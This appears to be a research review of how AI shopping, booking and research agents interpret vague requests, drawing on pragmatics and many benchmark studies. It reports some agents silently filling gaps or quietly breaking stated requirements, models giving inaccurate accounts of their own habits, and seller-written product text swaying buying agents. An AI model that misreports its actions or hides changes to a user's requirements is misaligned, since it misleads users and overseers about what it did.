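Wilson and Sperber's example of an empty glass shows why words usually deserve more weight. If a host merely notices a guest's empty glass, he can conclude that she *might* like a drink. If she waves it at him, he can generally conclude that she *would* like one, because she has made it obvious that she wants him to notice. Bagels in a basket are like the glass the host merely notices, because the principal put them there to buy bagels, not to tell the agent anything about eggs.

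### What changes when the listener is an agent

These theories' assumption that speakers cooperate transfers fairly well to AI agents, since a principal wants the right eggs and has no reason to mislead his own agent. The other assumptions are less reliable, and Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener with the wrong model of the speaker will draw the wrong conclusions. The table shows how wrong they can be in the egg example, giving the probability that the principal wants organic eggs after he types "eggs".

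| How he chooses his words | No order history | Past orders favour organic, and he expects the agent to use them | Same past orders, but he doesn't expect the agent to know them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types "eggs" whatever he wants | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rationality 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Rationality 3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The right interpretation of "eggs" depends on how carefully the principal chooses his words and what he thinks the agent knows. If he chooses them with care and doesn't know that the agent can see his past orders, "eggs" probably means any eggs. If he types "eggs" out of habit, the agent should infer nothing from the missing word and rely on his order history.

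People probably choose their words less carefully in real requests, such as ordering groceries on a phone, than in experiments. A rationality of 3 gave the best results in the mushroom game, where participants were told to choose the most helpful message from a menu. The game measured helpfulness by reward, so the number doesn't transfer exactly. People making real requests also leave words out to save effort, which the example ignores and which weakens the inference further.

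Shared context is the assumption that fails most clearly with AI agents. For Grice, the listener relies on context and background knowledge that both sides have and know or assume they share. An agent can have two years of receipts that the principal has forgotten, but no record of a breakfast conversation about ten guests. The principal may not know which information the agent has. He might leave out the guests because he mentioned them to a different assistant yesterday, or because the brunch is in his calendar and he assumes the agent has checked it.

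The model also requires the listener to know what else the speaker could have said. Suppose the original example had "any eggs" as a third option, with equal priors and rationality 1. Someone who would take any eggs now has a more precise phrase, so he says plain "eggs" only a third of the time. The probability that a speaker who says "eggs" would take any eggs then falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the original inference depended on leaving out one phrase. In practice, nobody can list everything a principal might have typed. The principal also may not know what the shop sells, and he can't imply that he is indifferent to pasture-raised eggs if he has never heard of them.

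### Can language models recognise an implicature?

Language models can draw many of the inferences that Grice described, at least in written tests. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, phi-4 and several models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 520 problems about short conversations, including indirect requests, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

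Adding a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt improved every model's accuracy, from 3.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 9.6 for phi-4. With that help, GPT-4o scored higher than people had on the same test. The comparison included a prompt that told the models to think step by step, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. For larger models, even naming a theory without explaining it added about one to three points. This suggests the models already had much of the ability but didn't always use it. The models improved most clearly on irony and less on indirect requests, the category closest to shopping.

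People who use an agent care more about whether the result suits them than about test scores. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) found that larger models interpreted implied requests more as people do. When the researchers prompted models to consider the implied intent, participants rated the replies as more relevant and of higher quality. In a follow-up where participants compared selected pairs directly, they preferred these replies more often than the ordinary ones. However, the replies were only text, so a poor interpretation had no practical consequences for the participants.

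A shopping agent has a harder task than the models in either study. Sato and colleagues gave their models a conversation and asked what a remark in it meant, which signalled that the remark needed interpreting. An agent told to "order the cheapest eggs for Sunday" gets no such signal, and it may lack the fact it needs to interpret the request. Models may also still struggle with some kinds of implicature. Hota and Jokinen cite earlier work that found persistent failures with implicatures that depend on *how* a speaker phrases something, which Levinson's rule about abnormal wording covers. A model with that weakness could order a pint of milk when asked for "the white stuff I put in coffee", even though the unusual wording suggests that the speaker means something other than ordinary milk.

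## How often do agents fill gaps without saying so, and with what?

An agent that notices a gap in a request may not mention it. In a test of everyday tasks by Song and colleagues, the average model stated an assumption 35.5% of the time when a needed fact was missing. Otherwise, the agents asked a question, left something out or filled the gap silently. Some model families filled gaps silently much more often than others.

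### What agents do when a fact is missing

Song and colleagues gave 18 models 86 tasks based on common uses of AI, including shopping recommendations, travel planning and appointments. Each model did every task three times, making 4,644 runs in all. The agents could search the web, run code, ask the user a question and submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, working from a private sheet of facts about that user. It revealed some of these facts only if the agent asked. If the sheet didn't answer a question, it replied that it had no strong feeling and left the decision to the agent.

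For each run, another model then looked for the first missing fact that could change the result and gave the agent's response one of five labels.

| Label | What it would mean for an order of eggs |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks how many eggs the principal needs, and holds the order |
| Proceeds and asks | Puts a dozen in the basket and asks whether that is enough |
| Flagged assumption | Puts a dozen in the basket and notes that it assumed twelve |
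| Unflagged assumption | Puts a dozen in the basket as if he had asked for twelve |
| Omits the dependent part | Leaves eggs out of the basket without explaining why |

An assumption is "stated" if the agent flags it and "silent" if it doesn't. Each run gets only one label, so a run in which the agent states its guess about quantity but silently picks caged eggs is labeled "stated". The labels don't depend on whether the guess was right, so some of the silent assumptions probably did no harm.

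Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, though some of the smaller ones did not. The Qwen 3.7 models and Google's models (Gemini 3.7 Flash and three sizes of Gemma 4) often filled the gap without asking or telling the user. Song and colleagues plot each model's shares as bars without printing the numbers, so readers can see which models stated their assumptions more often but can only estimate the difference.

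The models' habits seem fairly stable. The researchers used half the tasks to build a profile of each model across 23 kinds of behaviour, then compared it with profiles built from the other half. The closest match was the same model 90% of the time. A model's family is a less reliable guide to its behaviour, at least for Claude. Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 behaved so differently that the Claude models resembled each other less than the average pair of models in the study did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the study.

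The same model families differed when a request was impossible to meet in full, such as a four-star hotel in Manhattan for $60. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, again with exceptions among the smaller ones. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. For a booking, that could be worse than a silent assumption, because the user stated the requirement and so has more reason to think it was met.

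Models' descriptions of their own habits are a poor guide to what they do. When the researchers gave 14 of the models a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, the models said in 62.1% of answers that they typically make an assumption and flag it, but they did this only 35.5% of the time in practice. When asked about conflicting requirements, they always said they explain the problem and offer an alternative, which they did 42.8% of the time. Clear citations aren't a reliable sign either, since knowing how clearly an agent cited its sources reduced uncertainty about how it handled missing information by only 1.4%.

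### How reliable is the automated judge?

Qwen3.8-27B judged the runs without being shown which model had produced each one. Song and colleagues checked its labels against those of three people, who labelled 17 runs for all 23 behaviours. At least two of the three people agreed in 364 of the 391 cases, and the judge matched their majority label in 83.5% of those. Any two of the people agreed only about 63% of the time, so the labels leave room for interpretation.

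The judge's score looks better than the humans' partly because it leaves out the 27 cases in which all three people disagreed. More importantly for silent assumptions, people checked only 17 runs per behaviour, too few to show precisely how well the judge handled missing information. Favouritism towards the judge's own family, Qwen, doesn't seem to explain the split, since those models scored poorly.

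### Can a prompt or training change the habit?

The prompting experiment provides limited evidence about silent assumptions. The researchers told two Gemma 4 models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least often. When information was missing, this meant leaving out the affected part without asking or explaining, which few users would want. The frequency of this behaviour rose from 1.6% to 11.6% in the 31B model and stayed at 1.6% in the 12B model. The researchers did not test the obvious instruction, "tell the user what you assumed."

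A separate instruction to ask questions both before and after the first answer had a much larger effect. The larger model did this in 52.7% of cases, up from 6.3%, and the smaller one in 61.6%, up from 6.1%. Developers can apparently get these models to ask more, but the instruction still failed in a large share of cases.

Training on a more open model's behaviour didn't help either. Song and colleagues used two methods to train Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, then tested it on 17 new tasks. Its overall profile barely moved closer to Opus's. On missing information, it moved slightly further away with both methods, though the change wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of behaviours tested.

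### Research agents that don't notice the gap

An agent can't state an assumption it doesn't notice making. In their study of vague research questions, Wen and colleagues sorted 1,922 responses by whether they asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no awareness of the gap. The table covers the vaguest version of each question, from which the researchers removed every detail they could. The ranges are across three sets of questions.

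| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than DR Tulu. Both used the same tools and framework, so the difference probably comes from the models. But when the question lacked only the user's preferences, such as criteria for comparing products, GPT-5.4 asked in just 0% to 2.1% of cases. This is discouraging for shopping, where preferences are often the missing part. Newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6, have since replaced GPT-5.4.

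GPT-5.4 mini assigned the labels, which closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). The labels are based on the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their reports, so some assumptions may count as stated even though a user reading only the report would miss them.

Stating an assumption didn't lead to better answers. In three of the four kinds of vague question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, so the questions where they stated an assumption may have been harder to begin with. The experiment also didn't test the main benefit of stating an assumption, because there was no user to read and correct it.

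When questions were vaguer, fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor any document the agent had found. This suggests that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training to fill the gaps. One full question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

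### What 28 models book when nobody states a preference

Hotel bookings make it easier to measure what a model assumes when an instruction leaves gaps. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models from eight providers 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels. Half the tasks offered two hotels and half three. Each listing included the price, star rating, neighbourhood, review score, cancellation terms and other details. The prompt asked for a one-night stay and gave no budget or preference, so the model had to supply its own.

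In one task, the voco Times Square South had three stars and a review score of 8.0, and cost $148. The Kimpton Theta had four stars and a score of 8.2, and cost $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the voco, while DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4 Mini chose the Kimpton. Either hotel could suit a traveller, but hardly anyone would want an assistant to decide whether to spend another $133 without telling them.

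Kireyev works backwards from many such choices to the weight each model gives to price and quality, using a logit model, a standard tool in economics:

Pr(A) = σ(*c* + *f*(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *f*(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + γ · (*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>))

The left side is the probability of choosing hotel A over hotel B. The prices are *p*, and *f* converts a price into its effect on the hotel's appeal. The other details are *x*, and γ holds the weight of each one. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero means 50%. The term *c* captures any tendency to pick whichever hotel comes first. Each model received every task in two orders, which separates this tendency from the effects of price and quality.

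The fitted weights imply that if the voco and the Kimpton differed only in price, GPT-5.4 would choose the cheaper hotel about 99% of the time. Qwen3 30B-A3B, which barely responds to price, would choose it about 56% of the time.

On identical two-hotel tasks, the average price of the chosen room ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether they favoured price or quality. Closely related models also differed. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4's choices implied a value of $107 for one extra point of review score, compared with $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A booking service that switched to a smaller model to save money could therefore start booking more expensive hotels, and its users would have no obvious way to find out why.

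These valuations look high by human standards. Kireyev converted several published studies to the same scale and got at most about $61 per point, while the lowest reliable estimate for any model was $68. But those studies measured different things, and nobody has given the same tasks to people.

The dollar figures also depend heavily on the prompt. Phi-4 Mini's valuation fell from $1,020 to $147 when it could reason before answering, as many agents now do. An instruction to book for a value-conscious client raised the value that all six models tested placed on review scores, from $212 to $427 for GPT-5.4 Mini. This isn't necessarily a misreading, since "value-conscious" can mean wanting quality for the money, but it might not be what a client who hoped to spend less meant.

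### First on the list, or a familiar brand

Kireyev found that five models mostly ignored the hotels' details and chose whichever hotel was listed first. Llama 3.2 1B did this every time, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B in more than 98% of cases, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in about 88%. A model that ignored position would choose the first hotel half the time. All five are small models with downloadable weights, and newer models have replaced them, so these results are weak evidence about the leading agents. But a website that sets the order of its listings would determine nearly everything such a model booked.

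Of the other 23 models, 11 preferred each of the five large chains in the study (Hilton, Marriott, IHG, Hyatt and Wyndham) to an independent hotel of similar price and quality. Location explained part of this, as the number fell to seven once Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood. GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham was the strongest. Even after accounting for neighbourhood, the Wyndham name multiplied the model's odds of booking a hotel by about 3.4. Models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different companies.

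### How an online shop's layout changes the choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues found similar effects in a mock online shop. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a page of eight products in two rows. They told the models the shopper had given no particular requirements, and asked for a product that would suit a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to separate the effect of each. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested.

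All three models favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it was near the middle of the top row.

The next table starts with a product that has a 10% chance of selection and gives its chance after a single change.

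| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The penalty for sponsorship is somewhat reassuring for shoppers, but it applies only when the product's position stays the same. Advertisers often pay for a better position, so a sponsored product could still gain overall.

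The models also chose brands at different rates. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of fitness-watch trials, compared with about 25% for the other two models. The watches differed in more than brand, so these results isolate the effect of the brand name less well than the hotel study does.

The prompt told the agents to explain their choice and any assumptions about the shopper's needs, but the position effects still appeared. A stated assumption may therefore leave out something that affected the decision. Models also sometimes gave poor reasons for their choices, such as dismissing a lower price as a display error or a temporary discount when one of eight otherwise identical products was cheaper. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o, the model behind Operator, failed to choose the better product 71.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4.1.

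Sellers can exploit these tendencies without hiding instructions on the page. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices by 21.8 percentage points.

### Forced choices, simulated users and no payments

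The hotel and shop experiments force the agent to choose without asking whether a fourth star is worth another $133 or showing the user both hotels, so they measure what agents fill gaps with. The studies of everyday tasks and research questions measure how often agents fill gaps openly. Because those studies use different models and tasks, combining the two sets of results to estimate how often agents silently make bad purchases would be guesswork.

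The simulated user in Song and colleagues' study was also easier to consult than many real users. Three people rated a sample of its messages as highly natural (4.55 out of 5), but it answered whenever the agent asked. A real user may be in a meeting or have turned off notifications. Real users may also have no settled preference until they see the options, so a fixed sheet of facts represents them poorly.

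None of these experiments involved a real payment. The mock shop counted adding a product to the basket as a purchase, and the hotel test counted a single letter as a booking. Neither had a checkout page with extra fees or a confirmation step where someone might have noticed a poor choice. The experiments also don't establish which hotel or watch a particular person wanted, whereas benchmarks with hidden requirements give the agent an unstated need to meet.

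## How often do agents follow the wording and miss the purpose?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models several times each, and that only five answered correctly every time.

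Telling him to walk is a literal reading because it responds to the stated distance and ignores the reason for the trip. Anyone who knows what a car wash is can supply the missing fact, unlike the number of guests at a brunch, which is private.

### How strongly the distance pulls

Li and colleagues measured the pull of the short distance in seven models with downloadable weights: four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. For each distance *d* they calculated a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

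*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score favours walking. If the need to bring the car decided the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. If the need were only one consideration among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but sit lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

*s*<sub>car wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) + δ

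All seven models fitted the second description. The table gives four of them.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-20B scored +2.7, which means it favoured walking to the car wash by about 15 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer, but mostly because it gave walking low scores in general, even for getting a coffee 10 metres away. Its car wash score still changed with distance in much the same way as the others.

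The researchers read these probabilities directly, without letting the models write anything first, so models that normally reason before answering might do better in practice.

A low price misled the models less than a short distance did. In another test, Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the customer needed. Five of the six models chose the suitable business at every price, while GPT-OSS-20B chose it at 46% of the prices. This is mildly encouraging for shopping, where the tempting detail is more often a price than a distance.

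### Does the answer change when the need disappears?

A model that always says "drive" would pass the car wash test without understanding it. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired questions in which a small edit removes the unstated requirement. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They define selectivity as

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

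where *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the option that meets the requirement when it applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses the same option after the edit has removed the need. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always says "drive" scores 0.

| | Requirement applies (*p*<sub>A</sub>) | Requirement removed (*p*<sub>R</sub>) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
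| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the test took unnecessary precautions more often than they missed necessary ones. An agent with this habit would, for example, hire a van to collect a lamp. Literal readings were less common overall, but they were still common in questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination. On those questions, the models met the requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

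### Can a better prompt fix it?

Making a model write down the goal first can help a lot on the original car wash question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of several prompts. With no extra instructions, the model never recommended driving. Telling it that the car was parked in the user's driveway, along with other personal details, raised the success rate to 30%. A prompt that made the model set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised the success rate to 85% without adding any facts.

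The task line seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, Claude described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there.

The improvement disappeared in a longer prompt. Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same short prompt. Inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview coach, the same instructions succeeded in 0% or 30% of attempts, depending on the user profile. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In one answer, Claude recommended walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. Shopping services also use long prompts, so a fix that works on its own needs to be tested again inside the finished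 product.

Jo didn't include a version of the question in which walking was right, so the prompt may partly have made Claude more likely to recommend driving in general. Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on their pairs with four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, when DeepSeek R1 was prompted to break the goal into steps, and the gain was just 0.04. A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the key object or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 take unnecessary precautions 31 percentage points more often.

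### How newer models do

The newest models in CORE-100 answered most questions correctly, but the original car wash question is no longer a good test of them because their training data may include it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 new requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include numbers that could lead the model to start calculating.

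Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, identifying the problem and declining to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all four. Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in everyday use.

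Some models noticed the problem and carried on, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of all cases. A shopping agent that did this could mention that a charger doesn't fit the principal's phone and order it anyway.

### Why 48.3% is not an everyday pass rate

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) uses 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone to test agents that act instead of giving advice. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent must switch to mono sound, because each person might otherwise hear only one stereo channel. It must also centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing.

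GPT-5.2-pro had the highest pass rate of the 16 models, at 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5%. Gemma 3n E4B, a small model, had the lowest, at 4.9%. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones. To pass a scenario, a model had to meet every criterion. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria on average, so many of its failures were partial.

Many failures happened because agents didn't look for the information they needed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have found the missing information. In one of the three patterns they found, agents acted on what they saw first without checking for things like calendar conflicts.

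The pass rate depends heavily on how the researchers chose the scenarios. If a model solved a draft scenario, another model made it harder. The researchers then kept only the scenarios that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed. This removed the easy cases, which probably make up most of what people ask a phone to do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every model passed 80 of 100 ordinary requests and that GPT-5.2-pro passed 48.3% of the other 20. It would pass about 90% of the full 100, but its benchmark score would be only 48.3% because the filter removes the 80 that every model passed. The filter also removed scenarios that no model could solve, which raises the score. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the benchmark can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often they fail in ordinary use.

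### Shopping with implied requirements

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products. The shopper's message contains some of the requirements. The agent has to find the rest by opening the shopper's profile and asking the right question, and then recommend one product. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct in 57.1% of tasks and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest model, in 19.5%.

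Average accuracy was 51.8% when the message implied at most one requirement, 36.1% when it implied two, and 27.2% when it implied three or more. The total number of requirements had no such effect. Accuracy was lower with eight or nine requirements (34.8%) than with eleven or more (43.4%).

That result is weaker evidence than it looks that agents miss what shoppers leave unsaid, because many of the implied requirements are closer to riddles. In one task, the shopper wants a charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro USB. An agent that can't decode this has failed to identify a plug, but it may still understand why the shopper wants a charger.

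Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 searched a lot and asked questions late, if at all, while the GPT models searched less and asked early.

| Model | Searches per task | Questions per task | Share of the run before the first question | Tasks finished | Tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 50% | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 88.7% | 46.4% |
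| MiniMax M2.7 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 50% | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6% | 99.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 18% | 97.7% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.6 | 3.1 | 27% | 100% | 31.6% |

Asking early helped the GPT models finish but didn't give them a clear advantage on hidden requirements, which the shopper would reveal only in an answer. GPT-5.4 asked almost four questions per task and met 70.9% of these requirements, while Claude Opus 4.6 hardly asked anything and met 68.6%. Claude probably met many of them by accident. In the charger task, for example, the hidden requirements were a USB connection and a rating of at least 3.5 stars, which plenty of chargers have.

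The shoppers were scripts that gave answers when a question contained certain keywords. In a check of 651 relevant questions, 24 failed to trigger the right answer, so the scripts caused few of the misses.

### Conversations that lose the point

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations, in which Kimi-K2.6 played shoppers who revealed their needs gradually. One shopper asks for something useful for the kitchen, then reveals that they have little counter space and dislike noise. When shoppers wanted a single item, agents succeeded in 72% of conversations if the request was clear and 57% if it was ambiguous. Across all conversations, GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the general models, at 71%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 38%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

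A conversation counted as a success if it reached a purchase decision that the shopper could act on and that the product catalogue supported. GPT-5.5 rated the conversations, and its ratings exactly matched human ratings 88% to 97% of the time in a sample of 150. An ambiguous conversation can also fail because the shopper loses patience, so the 15-point drop isn't a count of literal readings.

Forgetting what shoppers had said seems to have been a larger problem than failing to ask useful questions. In conversations that shoppers abandoned, agents averaged 1.25 out of 2 for asking useful questions, compared with 1.43 in other conversations. Their average for keeping track of what the shopper had said was 0.23, compared with 0.98. An agent can learn that the shopper's counter is small and recommend a large appliance ten minutes later, which to the shopper looks much the same as never having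 understood the request.

### Unstated needs on a trip

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI travel agents on invented but consistent data about flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. Most requests described the travellers, for example as elderly or a family with children, without listing the facilities they would need. The agents could search but couldn't ask the traveller questions.

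The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully satisfactory plan for 46.2% of the 533 trips that were possible. Its most common failure was missing at least one unstated need, which happened in 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its next most common failure, allowing too little time to get between places on the same day, affected 13.3%. The other agents missed unstated needs in up to 91.2% of tasks.

These figures count trips with at least one unmet need, not the share of needs that went unmet. If a family's hotel in one city lacks a required facility, the whole trip fails this part of the test, even if everything else suits them. This standard is strict, but a good hotel in one city may not make up for an unsuitable one in another.

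### Treating the instruction as evidence

The most direct comparison between following an instruction's wording and following its purpose comes from software. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. In its main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

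Each task has five requirements, and the first instruction covers at most two. The researchers ran each model with two sets of background instructions. One told it to treat the user's request as complete and infer nothing more. The other told it to treat the request as evidence and inspect the project for what else the work needed. In a third condition, the user's request spelled out every requirement. The table gives the average share of requirements that four of the models met on their first attempt.

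| Model | Literal execution | Request as evidence | Everything spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% |

Each of the eight leading models tested scored 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points higher on the same requests when it treated them as evidence of the user's purpose. Even then, each scored well below what it could with full instructions.

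There is good reason to doubt that shopping agents would gain as much. Liu and colleagues made sure that an agent could discover every missing requirement in the project's files or by running the software. A shopping agent can likewise find a delivery fee on a checkout page, but perhaps only the principal knows that ten guests are coming to brunch. An agent told to look for evidence of the number of guests might settle for a poor guess.

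Software also gives clearer warnings than shopping does. The models did worse on the research tasks, where breaking a requirement often produced no error and the agent had to notice the problem in written records. Similarly, a shop will accept an order for six expensive eggs without any warning.

The scoring also differs. TiGanEval counts the requirements an agent meets, so adding an unnecessary feature doesn't lower the score unless it breaks something else. In a shop, unnecessary additions cost money. CORE-100 suggests that this difference matters, since its models were more likely to invent a requirement than to miss one.

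### Who decides what is obvious?

All these results depend on researchers knowing what the user would have wanted, and their judgments are sometimes doubtful. The charger in EComAgentBench must also work with the "2-COIN" operating system, which is an error in the product data that no shopper would ask for. In the AirPods scenario, the sound balance starts well to the right, and the agent fails unless it centres the balance. A user with weaker hearing in one ear might have set it that way on purpose, and the agent wasn't allowed to ask.

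The best way to confirm that an answer is obvious is to check it with people who didn't write the question. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review whether users would share the expectations in each scenario, and required unanimous agreement. They acknowledge that their scenarios may still not represent people of different ages, cultures and levels of technical experience.

Li and colleagues went further and had five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators rate each version of a question. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action. The researchers kept 100 of 141 candidates. They dropped one question because household bleach can treat a swimming pool, and another because many jewellers replace watch batteries. Judging by its identifier, a version of the car wash question was also rejected, though possibly for awkward wording rather than disagreement about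 the answer.

This process makes it hard to dismiss the remaining failures as trick questions, but it works better for physical facts, such as whether a car can get to a car wash by itself, than for preferences. In TREK, 15 annotators checked that the model itineraries were realistic, but fixed rules set which facilities each type of traveller needed. Qi and colleagues had scrapped an earlier set of rules about which traveller types could go together, partly because several relied on stereotypes about age or disability. A fit 75-year-old on a walking holiday may not need the facilities that the rules assign to elderly travellers, yet an agent that left them out would still fail the task.

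## Which day and time does a relative date mean?

The principal's words often leave the day of a booking open, although the right day should be easier to judge than whether a hotel suits an elderly traveller. People ask for "tomorrow", "this weekend" or "next Friday". These relative dates identify a day only if the listener knows which day the speaker is counting from, and "soon" doesn't identify one even then. Booking sites need a calendar date, so the agent has to convert the phrase.

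### Five steps from a phrase to a booking

The table follows a request for "a table tomorrow at 7" from someone in New York.

| Step | What the agent should use | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the reference moment, from which the phrase counts | The moment he sent the message | The agent counts from when it starts work, after midnight |
| Choose the time zone for that moment | New York | The agent uses its server's time zone |
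| Apply the offset, meaning the distance the phrase adds | One calendar day | The agent adds 24 hours on a night when the clocks change |
| Apply calendar conventions | 7 means 7 p.m. for dinner | The agent looks for a table at 7 a.m. |
| Write the date in the site's format | Month first on an American site | The site reads the month as the day |

Most of these mistakes produce another valid date or time, so the site accepts the booking and nobody sees an error message.

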